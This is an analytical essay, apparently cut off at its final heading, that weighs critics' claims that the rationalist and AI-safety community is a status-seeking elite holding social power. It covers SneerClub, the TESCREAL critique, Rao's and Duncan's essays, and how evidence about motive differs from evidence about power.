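# The Rationalist Community as a Status-Seeking Elite: The Criticism and the Evidence about Its Social Power

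## The rationalist community, its allies and SneerClub

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who found one another through a handful of blogs in the late 2000s. They share an interest in reasoning well, probability and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Their main website is LessWrong, their best-known writers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and many of them live in or near Berkeley, California. Philosophers also use "rationalism" for an older doctrine that set reason against sense experience, and Aspden (2021), who wrote a short memoir of the movement, complains that critics attack that doctrine by mistake.

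SneerClub is an online forum where people mock and criticise rationalists. It has run for about a decade, first on Reddit and later on awful.systems. Critics ranging from SneerClub's posters to US officials in 2026 say that rationalists and the AI-safety figures around them chase status and have become a powerful elite. Defenders reply that the community is small and often loses, and that its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), has excluded it.

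### From a group blog to a community

In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, started a group blog called Overcoming Bias. Psychologists had been cataloguing cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make when they judge evidence and odds, and the two men wanted to know what people could do about them.

Yudkowsky's essays from these years, which readers call the Sequences, are enormously long and cover topics including decision theory, quantum physics and the ethics of machines. Much of the material rests on the idea that a probability describes how confident a person is. On this view, "a 10% chance of nuclear war this century" is meaningful even though nobody can run the century a thousand times and count the wars. A careful thinker revises the number as evidence arrives. Rationalists call this way of thinking Bayesian, after Bayes' theorem,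 the formula for such revisions.

The essays also appealed to readers in a way that a statistics textbook does not. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan, a rationalist, finds an implicit promise that people who learn the art the essays teach can fix their own lives and join the "small elite" that shapes humanity's future. Brennan adds that the promise is false. At least as this insider remembers the appeal, the word "elite" was around well before any outside critic used it.

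LessWrong followed in 2009, in February according to the LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* or in early March according to the EA Forum's short history. Yudkowsky seeded the site with his old posts and opened it to other writers, using software modelled on Reddit's. Some of the first users came from his earlier mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. His research institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman machines, was already nine years old when LessWrong opened, so the interest in AI was there from the start.

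At its peak in those years, the site drew a little over 15,000 page views a day, according to the LessWrong Wiki, which is low traffic for a site with a reputation for influence in Silicon Valley. Yudkowsky widened its audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long fan novel published between 2010 and 2015 in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. A quarter of LessWrong users surveyed in 2013 said they had come to the site through the novel.

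Some of LessWrong's writers then left to start their own blogs. Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the site's most popular contributors, started Slate Star Codex in February 2013. Han names Katja Grace and Luke Muehlhauser among others who did the same in *Rat Traps*. Yudkowsky was by then spending most of his time on fiction, and LessWrong began to decline. Slate Star Codex had its own subreddit a year after its first post, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Alexander took the blog down in June 2020 and started its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021.

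The scattering changed who counted as a rationalist. Before 2013, a rationalist was roughly somebody who posted on LessWrong. Afterwards, a person could read Alexander on psychiatric drugs and American politics for years and pick up the vocabulary without ever opening LessWrong.

### The organisations

Three Berkeley nonprofits are central to the community. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, employs Yudkowsky and studies how superhuman AI could go wrong. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches workshops on clearer thinking. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference campus, Lighthaven.

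CFAR started as a spin-off of MIRI, and Lightcone operated for years as a project of CFAR, so counting them as three institutions partly means counting one social circle three times. MIRI announced CFAR's name in its progress report for April 2012; until then people had called it the "Rationality Group" or "Rationality Org". The circle has no obvious head. Brennan describes Yudkowsky as distant from community-building from the first group house onwards, and says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. He is the community's founding author and most famous member, but he does not run its forum or its campus.

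### Effective altruism and the AI-safety field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It got its name in 2011 and owes much of its philosophy to Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, none of whom came from LessWrong. Effective altruists give to malaria prevention, farm-animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI safety.

The two movements share people and habits of reasoning. The most important habit is calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose someone offers to pay you $10 if two coins both land heads and asks for $1 if they don't. You will probably lose, since the chance of two heads is only one in four. But the bet is worth 0.25 × $10 − 0.75 × $1 = $1.75 on average, so by this reasoning you should take it. By the same calculation,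 a small chance of preventing human extinction can look better than a safe donation to a clinic. This reasoning led a movement that began with a focus on poverty to spend heavily on AI.

The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlap only partly. Many effective altruists care about mosquito nets and find the rationalists odd, and some rationalists have no interest in charity. Even on SneerClub, one poster told a newcomer that rationalists discuss effective altruism a lot but neither created it nor own it.

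The AI-safety field is wider still and includes the researchers, funders and policy groups who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. MIRI was one of the first organisations in it, and rationalists were worrying about the subject when few others were. Many people in the field today are neither rationalists nor effective altruists, but rationalists still write some of its most visible work. Such work is typically credited to them only in part. Brennan, for example, credits *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive, to a "mostly-rationalist team".

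### Who counts as a member

The rationalist community has no membership list, and the people a researcher would most like to classify tend to resist the label. Aspden writes, "Like most rationalists, I do not identify as a rationalist," and in the same piece calls the Sequences "our holy text". Aspden is joking, but a researcher who counts only people who accept the label will miss some of the most committed.

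Han has the opposite profile. Han began reading the blogs in 2015, read and enjoyed the Sequences, followed several of the writers, and eventually grew bored with the imitators. Han never felt moved to attend a meetup and took no part in the community on LessWrong. Han therefore counts as a member by readership but clearly not by participation, and *Rat Traps* is a critical essay.

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist with a popular blog. In a comment under his post *Not the critic who counts*, he describes the danger of criticising a field seriously: the thoughtful people in it become so keen to discuss the criticism that "before long you've basically become a member". He says this is more or less what happened to him with the rationalists. His career in quantum computing owes nothing to them, so it is unclear whether a tally of the community's influence should include his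 professorship.

Who counts as part of the community matters more in the case of the Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchists that formed around the Bay Area community and then turned against its leaders and organisations. Brennan writes of links between the group and six violent deaths, and treats it as one of perhaps half a dozen strange groups that the rationalist community has hosted. A rationalist who wanted to disown the Zizians could point out that they had broken with everybody else, but might still credit the community with a stranger's good forecast about Covid-19. Critics may be tempted to do the opposite, and a wide boundary helps their case when they count billionaires.

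Whether the rationalists are powerful therefore depends on who counts as one. If the group includes only the staff of the three nonprofits and the regulars on LessWrong, it has a forum, a campus and some workshops. The answer changes a good deal if it also includes people whom the blogs shaped. Han recalls that an attentive reader could watch the current moment in AI take shape "frame by frame", including the emergence of the people who went on to form Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. A definition that includes effective altruism also brings in its donors.

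Critics draw the widest boundaries around the community. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group rationalism and EA with five other philosophies, including transhumanism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices), under the acronym TESCREAL. Aaronson's list of SneerClub's typical targets includes Yudkowsky, Alexander and Hanson, but also the investor Paul Graham, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Elon Musk. Including Musk makes the group undeniably powerful, but his power comes from his companies and his fortune, which he would have even if LessWrong had never existed.

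Any of these boundaries can be used, but switching between them partway through an argument is a mistake, for example using the narrow group to establish a shared ideology and the wide group to add up the money.

### Where SneerClub came from

Reddit has long had forums where people with some academic training post bad arguments from elsewhere on the internet and laugh at them. Users of one such forum, r/badphilosophy, kept posting material about Yudkowsky and LessWrong. Similar posts appeared on its sister forums for other disciplines, and some of the material did not fit neatly into any of them. SneerClub began as a single place for all of it.

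SneerClub's starting date is slightly uncertain. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* describes the forum as active since 2016, but r/badphilosophy advertised it with the line "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". The founders seem to have been contributors to r/badphilosophy, according to the same entry.

SneerClub's name comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote before the forum existed. He described "a standard Internet phenomenon" of sneer clubs, groups who gather to pick on designated targets and congratulate one another on each hit. He guessed that such clubs attract people with "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). One of his two examples was RationalWiki, a sceptics' encyclopaedia hostile to LessWrong, which he thought had started by mocking homeopathy and moved on to subjects it understood less well. The other was a Harry Potter fan-fiction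 forum whose members, he thought, saw themselves as an elite and turned on his novel because an outsider's success threatened their status.

SneerClub's founders put the comment in their sidebar, where a subreddit normally explains its purpose. Some LessWrong users take this at face value, as bullies adopting a description of bullies. SneerClub's side calls it sarcasm, which seems the more natural reading, though the difference may not matter much to the people targeted by the posts. The comment also complicates the history of the quarrel, because Yudkowsky was attributing his critics' behaviour to a hunger for status before SneerClub existed. LessWrong users have since called SneerClub's members "status maximizers", and each camp now explains the other's behaviour as status-seeking.

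Many people who post on SneerClub are former readers of LessWrong or Slate Star Codex who liked the community's stated aims but came to think it was bad at meeting them. One was a psychology student who at first enjoyed the posts on bias, then noticed that they gave new names to textbook concepts. Others are computer scientists or philosophers who object to what Yudkowsky does with their subjects. The forum leans left, and Marxists are more common there than in the general population, though one self-described Marxist on the forum put them well short of a majority. All of this comes from members' descriptions of themselves in threads, which show what kinds of people post there but are weak evidence of their proportions.

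Aaronson, a regular target of SneerClub, looked there for discussion of the underlying questions, such as whether machines far more intelligent than humans are possible, and reports that he never found any. The archives do contain some. A newcomer who had found the forum by searching for "effective altruism" started a thread in which another visitor asked why anyone would call work on existential risk charlatanry, and got a long, courteous reply about invented probabilities and the limits of intelligence. But the forum's rules discourage debate unless it is amusing, and most threads follow them.

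In 2023 SneerClub gained a second forum on awful.systems, which also hosts an archive of the old Reddit threads. The Reddit forum continues as a "twin". The newer forum is small, with 969 readers listed on its page in autumn 2024 and 1,247 in spring 2026.

### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint that runs from SneerClub to Washington contains three separate claims, and people on both sides tend to treat them as one.

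The criticism makes three claims. The first is that rationalists seek status, meaning the esteem or deference that others give a person or group, and that this explains their behavior better than their stated worry about AI does. The second is that they form an elite, a small group with a disproportionate share of the positions, money or esteem that give power. The third is that they hold social power, the ability to change what others do, decide or discuss, even when those others resist.

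Seeking status, having influence and placing friends in good jobs are separate things, and any one can happen without the others. A LessWrong commenter may want only the admiration of other LessWrong commenters and have no influence. Yudkowsky could be indifferent to rank and still have changed what the heads of AI companies talk about. A community might place its friends in a dozen good jobs and still lose every decision it cared about.

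The usual arguments on both sides confuse wanting status with having power. Defenders point to the community's defeats, but a group that loses constantly may want status all the more. When critics quote an embarrassing remark about wanting to be important, they give some evidence of one person's motive but none about whether anybody listened.

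## What the critics claim

### Amateurs who want a professor's standing

SneerClub's posters seldom make a complete argument, but they repeat a few complaints that together form a rough theory of what rationalists want.

One complaint is about scholarship. The psychology student who noticed LessWrong giving new names to textbook concepts also objected that its writers substituted armchair theorising for history and social science. The student thought their grasp of philosophy was even worse, and referred doubters to Yudkowsky's arguments with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. Another poster provided a transcript in which Pigliucci asks whether it would be murder to shut down the old body when a mind is copied into a computer. Yudkowsky answers that killing either of two running copies would be murder, but that if the body is unconscious before the copying starts and never wakes up, only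 one person ever continues. The poster called this "Olympic level gymnastics".

But philosophers have long defended similar views, in which a person survives as long as exactly one later being carries on their memories and character. The transcript is decent evidence that Yudkowsky's idea wasn't new, but it does little to show that it was nonsense.

Posters also say that rationalists rank people by intelligence. One poster on awful.systems wrote that rationalists want "one hierarchy of power and capability", with a godlike machine at the top, then themselves, then their admirers, and everybody else at the bottom. The same poster reads Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel as teaching that intelligence measures a person's worth.

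Another poster described people with advanced degrees or technical training who are bitter that these have not brought them more status and influence. Strictly, the poster was talking about TPOT ("that part of Twitter"), a loose scene that grew up alongside the rationalists and partly in reaction to them. The poster added that Bay Area investors had until recently been careful to fund very few of these people.

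Together, the critics' complaints form a fairly coherent account of a motive. Someone who thinks intelligence should decide rank, and who is confident of his own, will believe that professors got their authority by waiting their turn. Inventing a new vocabulary lets such a person be the founder of a subject instead of a beginner in it.

But someone who never took the course would also rename its concepts, even if they didn't want deference. The posters support their theory with quotations and memories of how the community felt from inside. Those are reasonable grounds for calling some rationalists arrogant, but they don't show whether rationalists rename concepts because they want deference or because they don't know the literature.

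### From cranks to a network

The resentment explanation only works if rationalists lack the status they crave. By 2026, critics were making nearly the opposite complaint. An awful.systems poster joked that Yudkowsky may be right that history will remember him, but as a Rasputin rather than an Einstein. Rasputin was a mystic who held no office and had no credentials, but he had influence over the Russian imperial family.

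Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, turns the old complaint about amateurs into one about money and regulation. Greenwood imagines a country that declines to regulate drones, ignores the aeronautical engineers who study collisions with passenger jets, and spends almost all its money on recent graduates and "oddball drone bloggers" who think deeply about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The analogy works only if superhuman AI is as silly a worry as dogs with thumbs, which is the point in dispute. It is more persuasive about expertise. Aviation has a profession with a long record of keeping people alive, and Greenwood can fairly ask why AI should be regulated with less expertise.

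The software engineer Ian Duncan argues in *Who Owns the Machines?* (2026) that people who expected language models to become a vengeful god got a hearing because the technology improved, not because they became more persuasive. He recalls that when he moved to the Bay Area, a month before the pandemic, the best model available to the public lost its thread after a few sentences, and these people sounded like "a handful of crackpots in a corner". Duncan says nobody in the Senate would be returning their calls if later progress had not made them look prescient.

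This explanation is slightly awkward for the critics, because if the rationalists rose mainly because AI progressed, they owe less to their skill at gaining status than the word "elite" suggests, and something to having been right early. Duncan replies that a person can be right that a technology will be powerful and wrong about what it will do. Many people in 1995 correctly expected the internet to be enormous, but some of them also wrongly expected it to bring a golden age of informed democratic debate.

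The charge has since spread to people who had no part in these disputes. US officials made their own versions of it in 2026, and the political news site Talking Points Memo published *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, whose writer admitted finding the debate over AI safety hard to understand.

No single critic states the whole case, but at its strongest it runs roughly like this:

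1. Rationalists believe they judge evidence better than most experts do, and inside the community being a rationalist counts as a sign of good judgement.
2. Their central belief, that a few clear thinkers must save humanity from AI, flatters the people who hold it. They therefore have a reason to keep it that has nothing to do with its truth.
3. People from the community now work in the leading AI companies, in the organisations that test those companies' models, and in the foundations that pay for AI-safety work.
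4. From these positions they decide which dangers count as "AI safety", and so which dangers get money, research and laws.
5. They share friends, employers and donors, so they cannot act as independent checks on one another, and nobody else is doing the checking.

*Conclusion:* a small group holds power over AI that it has not earned by demonstrated expertise and that outsiders cannot hold to account.

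The conclusion would still follow without the remark about flattery, because a sincere and modest clique with these jobs would have the same power. The argument does require that the jobs involve real decisions and that the people in them act together, or at least alike. Those are factual claims, and the critics differ a good deal in how far they try to support them.

### TESCREAL, an argument from ancestry

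Gebru and Torres started using the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They set out to explain why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could match people at most mental work. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes much of this pursuit to a "normative framework", or shared set of values.

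Gebru and Torres trace the seven ideologies to common founders and to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which sorted people by supposed intelligence. According to these ideologies, superhuman AI will bring utopia if it goes well and extinction if it goes badly. Because either outcome would matter far more than anything else, they argue, believers can justify almost any project that bears on it. Biased algorithms and environmental damage seem trivial compared with human extinction, so believers give low priority from the start to the people these problems harm.

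The evidence is mostly intellectual history about who read whom, who founded what, and which phrases recur. Some of it is good. For example, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay by Torres, notes that the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen for a while described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList", so the label fits at least one person.

But Andreessen is also a problem for the argument. In a 2023 manifesto he condemned people who slow AI down as, in effect, murderers, while Yudkowsky wants the building of superhuman AI to stop. Torres knows this, and presents AI's boosters and doomsayers as rival branches of one family. That may well be true as history, but it is difficult to support as a claim about power. Social power has to change what people do, and the two branches push for opposite changes, so Andreessen's fortune and Yudkowsky's readership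 can't simply be added together.

Defenders have mostly answered that the TESCREAL label groups together people who have little in common. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, and objects that Torres treats separate philosophies as a single movement and takes thought experiments out of context. Cosmism is one of the seven ideologies the label covers, but Oliver Habryka of LessWrong says, "I've never in my life met a cosmist." The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account highly polemical and thinks it leaves out parts of the history of AI that don't fit it. Torres replied that polemic is in the eye of the beholder.

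The appeal to ancestry is also weak because the beliefs of a field's founders don't show what its members want today. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but nobody infers from this what a statistician at a census office wants. Descent would matter if rationalists had inherited the habit of ranking people by intelligence, as SneerClub's posters say they have. But the evidence for that would be how rationalists behave now, and the eugenicists' views would add little to it.

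Some researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination by existing systems, explain the same priorities by social position. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records their charge that the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is elitist. They argue that biased software mostly hurts minorities, so comfortable people worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would also affect them. This argument doesn't depend on anyone wanting esteem. It does seem to predict that the most comfortable people will worry most about extinction, but Andreessen, who is very unlikely to be harmed by a biased welfare algorithm, campaigns against slowing AI down.

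### A count of who sets the research agenda

Followers of Gebru and Torres have since tried to measure the displacement. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics, reliability, or general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers (about 35 a year) to 6.4% (about 1,300 a year) and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race.

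These numbers are better evidence than a family tree. They show that a way of thinking about AI's dangers that came partly from rationalists has become a sizeable research field, and that the field includes very little work on what its critics care about. However, Silva attributes the political shift behind this to "political and monetary influence", and a count of abstracts cannot test that. Language models became far more capable and widely used during the same six years, which would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway. The definition of safety also includes work on interpreting and securing highly capable systems, so a graduate student's work on stopping a chatbot from leaking passwords could count towards the 6.4% even if the student had never heard of LessWrong.

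In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) summarise scholars' complaint that ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made AI safety too uniform and shut out people who weren't in the group. They also report that the field has broadened in response, for instance into the engineering of whole systems and the technical side of governance. If so, some of the growth that alarms the critics has moved the field away from the rationalists.

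### The promise of mattering

Brennan's 2025 essay is the best evidence about motive among the developed accounts, and it comes from a rationalist who is explaining cults and has no particular interest in proving that the community is powerful. Its claim that the Sequences implicitly promise readers a place in a small elite is an interpretation, but Brennan's interviews give some idea of how the promise felt to those who believed it. Newcomers often want a trustworthy authority to improve their thinking and then give them a part in a grand plan to save humanity. Mike Blume, who lived in the first rationalist group house, recalls getting out of bed when he was tired because the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He had arrived depressed and unemployed, and he thinks the house did him good. Another interviewee, who knew the Zizians, said their beliefs gave them "a story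 in which they matter".

There are also hints of a pecking order. Brennan advises rationalists not to treat people as uncool, or their lives as pointless, if they can't work in AI safety, which suggests that some rationalists do. One interviewee said that early members, after succeeding, made it harder for others to follow them, though Brennan isn't sure this is right.

The same essay counts against the idea that the typical rationalist has power. Brennan writes that many of those who want to help with AI lack the skills for it. The lucky ones get repeated rejections or go from one small grant to the next, while the others end up in a dysfunctional group.

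Critics should be careful with this evidence, because it comes from ten people with some connection to unusual and often disastrous groups, whose members probably wanted to be important more than most people do. Wanting to matter is also not quite the same as wanting status, since someone could gladly prevent human extinction without ever getting the credit. Brennan says that most rationalists adjust well to finding that the work is paperwork and small changes to code, and Blume now works as a programmer and gives money away. Brennan's "most" is an insider's impression rather than a count, though it draws on having met many rationalists.

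### Rao's neighbours

Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, thinks the rationalists' power is growing in somewhat alarming ways and needs checks and balances. He used to consider them mostly harmless. He started his blog, Ribbonfarm, at about the same time as Overcoming Bias, shared many of its readers and made friends among the rationalist insiders. Overcoming Bias then grew into what he calls a "powerhouse institutional landscape" that shapes the future of AI, while he remained an individual blogger.

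Rao objects to the rationalists' style of reasoning combined with their urge to act on it, but he does not accuse them of chasing status. He says that the movement's stated aims are not generally malign and that his friends in it have at least as much integrity as he does. He thinks rationalists are good at saying they are 60% confident rather than 80%, but bad at doubting the framework they used to calculate the number. That framework already determines what counts as valuable, which problems come first and who is entitled to rank them. A foundation officer who reasons this way might agonise over whether a grant has a one-in-five or a one-in-ten chance of success, but never ask whether the people it affects would have chosen the same goal.

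This criticism of power doesn't rely on claims about motive, which makes it stronger, but it depends heavily on whom Rao includes. His subject is the "EA formation", which covers philanthropy, rationalism, longtermism, research on existential risk, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He includes anyone who has been shaped by the ideas and acts on them, whether or not they are a member.

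The formation is defined to include parts of the AI industry, so the claim that it influences AI is largely true by definition. The definition also makes the thesis hard to refute, because an effective altruist who fights with the rest of the movement still counts as someone the movement formed. After twenty years of watching, Rao is a good witness to how the institutions grew and how the people in them behave. His observations are less useful for working out how much of what happened in AI would have gone differently without those people.

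### Duncan's reference check

Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) appeared a day before Rao's essay, in the week after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. It aims to tell ordinary readers who is giving these warnings. Duncan describes a social scene whose friendships and funding run through the institutions that now ask for the public's trust, but rejects the idea of a conspiracy, writing that these people "are not a secret society coordinating over dinner".

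He documents the scene well. In December 2025 nearly five hundred people filled a Berkeley music hall for Secular Solstice, a ceremony with a choir and readings about humanity's possible end. Employees of organisations trying to build AI sat in the same audience as employees of organisations trying to contain it. Raymond Arnold, who founded the event, also helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven and calls himself a kind of village priest. The social overlap is real, and some members are proud of it. But colleagues and competitors attend the same church in many towns, and one would want to see a decision that these friendships changed before calling the community powerful.

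A Chinese version of the essay, Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), contains the sharpest account of how status might work inside the community. It argues that a group formed to overcome irrationality gradually comes to treat membership as proof that a person has overcome it. "Rationalist" then becomes a credential for superior judgement, which is the main thing members respect in one another. This improves on SneerClub's theory because it doesn't require anyone to be resentful. People could join out of curiosity and still end up in a system that rewards them for seeming wise. But the mechanism is an assertion, and testing it would require checking whether rationalists trust a member's opinion more than an equally informed outsider's.

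Duncan writes that the community's alumni "staff the labs, the safety institutes, and the philanthropic organizations" that define AI safety. Huxiu's summary goes further and places the people who evaluate AI and the people they evaluate in one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances. A claim about so few people is easy to test, because anyone with a list of names could look up who holds which job and who has recused himself from what.

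The essay also traces a route to power through Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who wants to replace democracy with something like corporate rule. According to Huxiu, Yarvin posted on the community's forum before he started his own blog, the investor Peter Thiel has funded both him and the rationalists, and Vice President JD Vance acknowledges his influence. Each of these claims may be true, but Thiel has also placed AI-safety advocates, including Yudkowsky, in the "legion of the Antichrist", so he is unlikely to help them influence the White House. The charge of guilt by association is fair here, because Yarvin's access to Vance is evidence of his own influence rather than the community's.

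Readers told Duncan that the whole essay was an ad hominem, attacking the people instead of their ideas. In his October follow-up, he replies that the movement's message has two parts. The first, "AI is very likely to kill everyone", is a claim about the world, and he argues against it on its merits. The second, "We are the people who should be trusted to keep AI safe", is a request for a position of trust, and he calls looking into an applicant's record "a reference check". The distinction is a good one, but much of the record he cites is about misconduct inside the community, which bears on whether rationalists deserve power, not on whether they have any.

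The follow-up also estimates how closely connected people in the Bay Area are. Someone who works closely with about 150 people at each job, and changes jobs every two to four years, will have some 600 colleagues after a decade. If each of those colleagues has 600 of their own, that makes 600 × 600 = 360,000 people, roughly the number of engineers in the region. Duncan concludes that everyone in the industry is about two connections away from everyone else, and that oversight drawn from such a pool is independent in name only. He concedes that the calculation ignores overlap between people's circles, so it overstates anyone's reach across the region and understates how interconnected a close-knit group within it becomes.

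But the arithmetic applies equally to database engineers who have never heard of Yudkowsky. If two degrees of separation were enough to compromise an evaluator, the Bay Area could not produce an independent evaluator of any philosophy. The sensible conclusion is about institutions, not rationalists. Huxiu's version of the essay proposes remedies that fit this conclusion, and a government could adopt them without judging whether rationalists are vain: compulsory disclosure of interests, independent replication of results, and outside supervision.

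### Choosing the worst quotations

Much of the evidence on SneerClub consists of embarrassing things that rationalists have written. A commenter under Aaronson's February 2019 post *De-sneering my life* objected that any large, mixed group will look bad if you collect its worst remarks and ignore everything else. The commenter then invited readers, "in the same spirit", to open the SneerClub moderators' posting histories and sort them by controversy. Aaronson answered that doing this had helped him begin to recover.

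Another commenter tried to answer the objection. This person had given up arguing in the "Culture War" threads on Slate Star Codex's subreddit after more than two years and now read SneerClub for relief. The commenter admitted to cherry-picking some links but asked readers to look at how many upvotes each remark had received and how few the replies had. The commenter also cited an analysis of survey data on the blog's comment section, which found a different political balance after weighting people by how often they posted. This is the right kind of answer, because a quotation is better evidence about a group when the group visibly approved of it. Quotations about wanting to join an elite would need the same kind of support, which SneerClub's posters rarely provide.

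Aaronson's post is the fullest account of being a target. He spent hours every week reading SneerClub, and lay awake wondering why two thousand Redditors hated him and what he could say to make them hate him less. The posters had begged him to stop reading. He traces the habit to childhood bullying, which left part of his mind always looking for proof that society despises people like him, and he could find that proof on SneerClub whenever he looked. Its members noticed this fear and mocked it, which he compares to a mugger lecturing his victim about an exaggerated fear of muggers. He eventually stopped reading the forum entirely and reported that his life had improved.

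Aaronson's post shows that the mockery hurts, and that a professor with a large readership can feel like the weaker party. People on both sides tend to forget that a person's feelings reveal little about how much power he has. Aaronson ends by saying that his enemies can only do him the harm he allows, which is true of few people whom the powerful have singled out. The post does less to answer SneerClub's arguments. One commenter complained that he had accused the forum of bad faith without giving an example, and was answering its criticisms with pity.

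### The mirror charge

Somebody once asked users of both LessWrong and SneerClub what they would tell the other side to help it understand how they see the world. A moderator closed the SneerClub discussion. On LessWrong, a user said that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw dung. Another replied that SneerClub's members were "status maximizers coordinating around a leftist narrative" who did not really believe the narrative and wanted little besides status.

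The theory behind this is the same as SneerClub's, applied to different people. Each side sees that the other's writing wins approval from friends and concludes that the writers were seeking approval. Suppose that half the posters on a mocking forum want applause and half are angry about bad scholarship. Both groups will post the same jokes, so readers cannot tell from the jokes which motive a poster has. Likewise, a LessWrong writer who wants admiration and one who fears AI will both write long essays about AI. Both sites also show votes beside each comment, so if collecting votes proves that a writer wants status, it proves this about writers on both sites.

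Even a correct account of people's motives would settle very little about whether their claims are true. Vain rationalists can be right about AI, and critics who bully them can be right that a LessWrong post renames a concept from a psychology textbook.

The LessWrong user proposed a test, promising to think better of SneerClub members if one posted an interesting critique on LessWrong, and predicting that none would. But this is a poor test of sincerity, because a clever status-seeker would gladly write such a critique for a new audience, and a sincere critic who expected to be compared to a chimpanzee might reasonably stay away.

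A few people in both camps have noticed the symmetry. On LessWrong, one user replied sarcastically to the talk of status maximizers that "ingroups and outgroups never have anything in common". On awful.systems, a poster complained that rationalists love inventing labels for their enemies, such as "sneer clubs", then admitted to doing much the same to rationalists in the same comment.

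## What would show status-seeking, and what would show power

### Prestige, dominance and power

People can win status by frightening others or by impressing them. In *The evolution of prestige*, the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001) call the first dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, and the second prestige, which is deference that people give freely. They argue that prestige exists because humans learn so much from one another. In their account, natural selection favoured people who could pick out the most successful person and copy them, and copying works best up close, so learners flatter and defer to the people they want to learn from in exchange for access to them. *Social Status*, an essay on the blog Melting Asphalt, points out that people avoid the dominant but seek out the prestigious and enjoy their company.

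According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, every study that measured both prestige and dominance, and accounted for the statistical overlap between them, found that they were separate. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* reports that neither kind of hierarchy was related to members' knowledge of the task. If that is typical, the esteem rationalists give one another is a poor guide to who is right about AI.

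If rationalists are after status, it is almost certainly prestige, since people don't quote the Sequences out of fear of Yudkowsky. SneerClub's posters mostly accuse rationalists of wanting prestige they haven't earned, whereas Rao and the officials in Washington are worried about power. *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*, which compares children with other primates, defines power as control over other people's outcomes "by granting or withholding valued resources". By this definition, a blogger with ten thousand admirers and no budget has status but no power, while a grant officer may have plenty of power without being admired.

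That definition is a little too narrow for this dispute, because an admired writer can also change what people who control budgets think about. Prestige can become social power if the admirers run companies, but showing that this happened takes more evidence than a count of admirers.

### Why "they do it for status" is hard to refute

Robin Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky, is also one of the best-known defenders of the idea that people seek status while claiming nobler motives. In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), he and the writer Kevin Simler argue that people hide their desire for status even from themselves, because believing in a noble motive makes it easier to persuade others of it. Critics who say that rationalists really want to look clever are therefore using a theory that one of the community's founders helped to popularise.

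Education is one of Hanson's favourite examples. Students pay a great deal for university but are pleased when a lecturer cancels a class, which would be odd if they were paying for knowledge. Hanson, building on work by the economist Michael Spence, argues that a degree is largely a signal to employers that the graduate is bright and diligent, whether or not the lectures taught anything useful. Such a signal works only if people who have the quality can send it more easily than people who lack it.

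One could easily tell the same story about rationalists. A 10,000-word essay on how AI might kill everyone shows that the writer is patient and good with abstractions. Putting the risk at 12%, where a neighbour would say "unlikely", shows that the writer is comfortable with numbers.

As with SneerClub's jokes, a sincere person would do these things too. Suppose a critic thinks a certain writer is equally likely to be mainly sincere or mainly after esteem. If 90% of sincere people and 90% of esteem-seekers in the writer's position would produce the long essay, reading it should not change the critic's estimate. But if the writer does something that 60% of sincere people and only 20% of esteem-seekers would do, the odds become 0.6 to 0.2, or three to one, which is a 75% chance that the writer is mainly sincere. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, an act is evidence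 about motive only if one motive makes it more likely than the other does.

Critics can also stretch signalling explanations to fit any behaviour. They can say that a rationalist who boasts wants status, that one who is modest is signalling modesty, and that one who resigns in protest is showing off his integrity. A critic who counts every behaviour as status-seeking hasn't learned anything about rationalists. Hanson's example of the cancelled class is better, because the official motive predicts that behaviour badly.

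Most people are motivated by both sincerity and status. Mike Blume, whom Brennan interviewed, got out of bed to save the universe and also seems to have felt better for being the sort of person who was saving it. We probably can't determine which was his real motive, so it is more useful to ask what people do when sincerity and status would lead them to act differently.

### Three tests of motive

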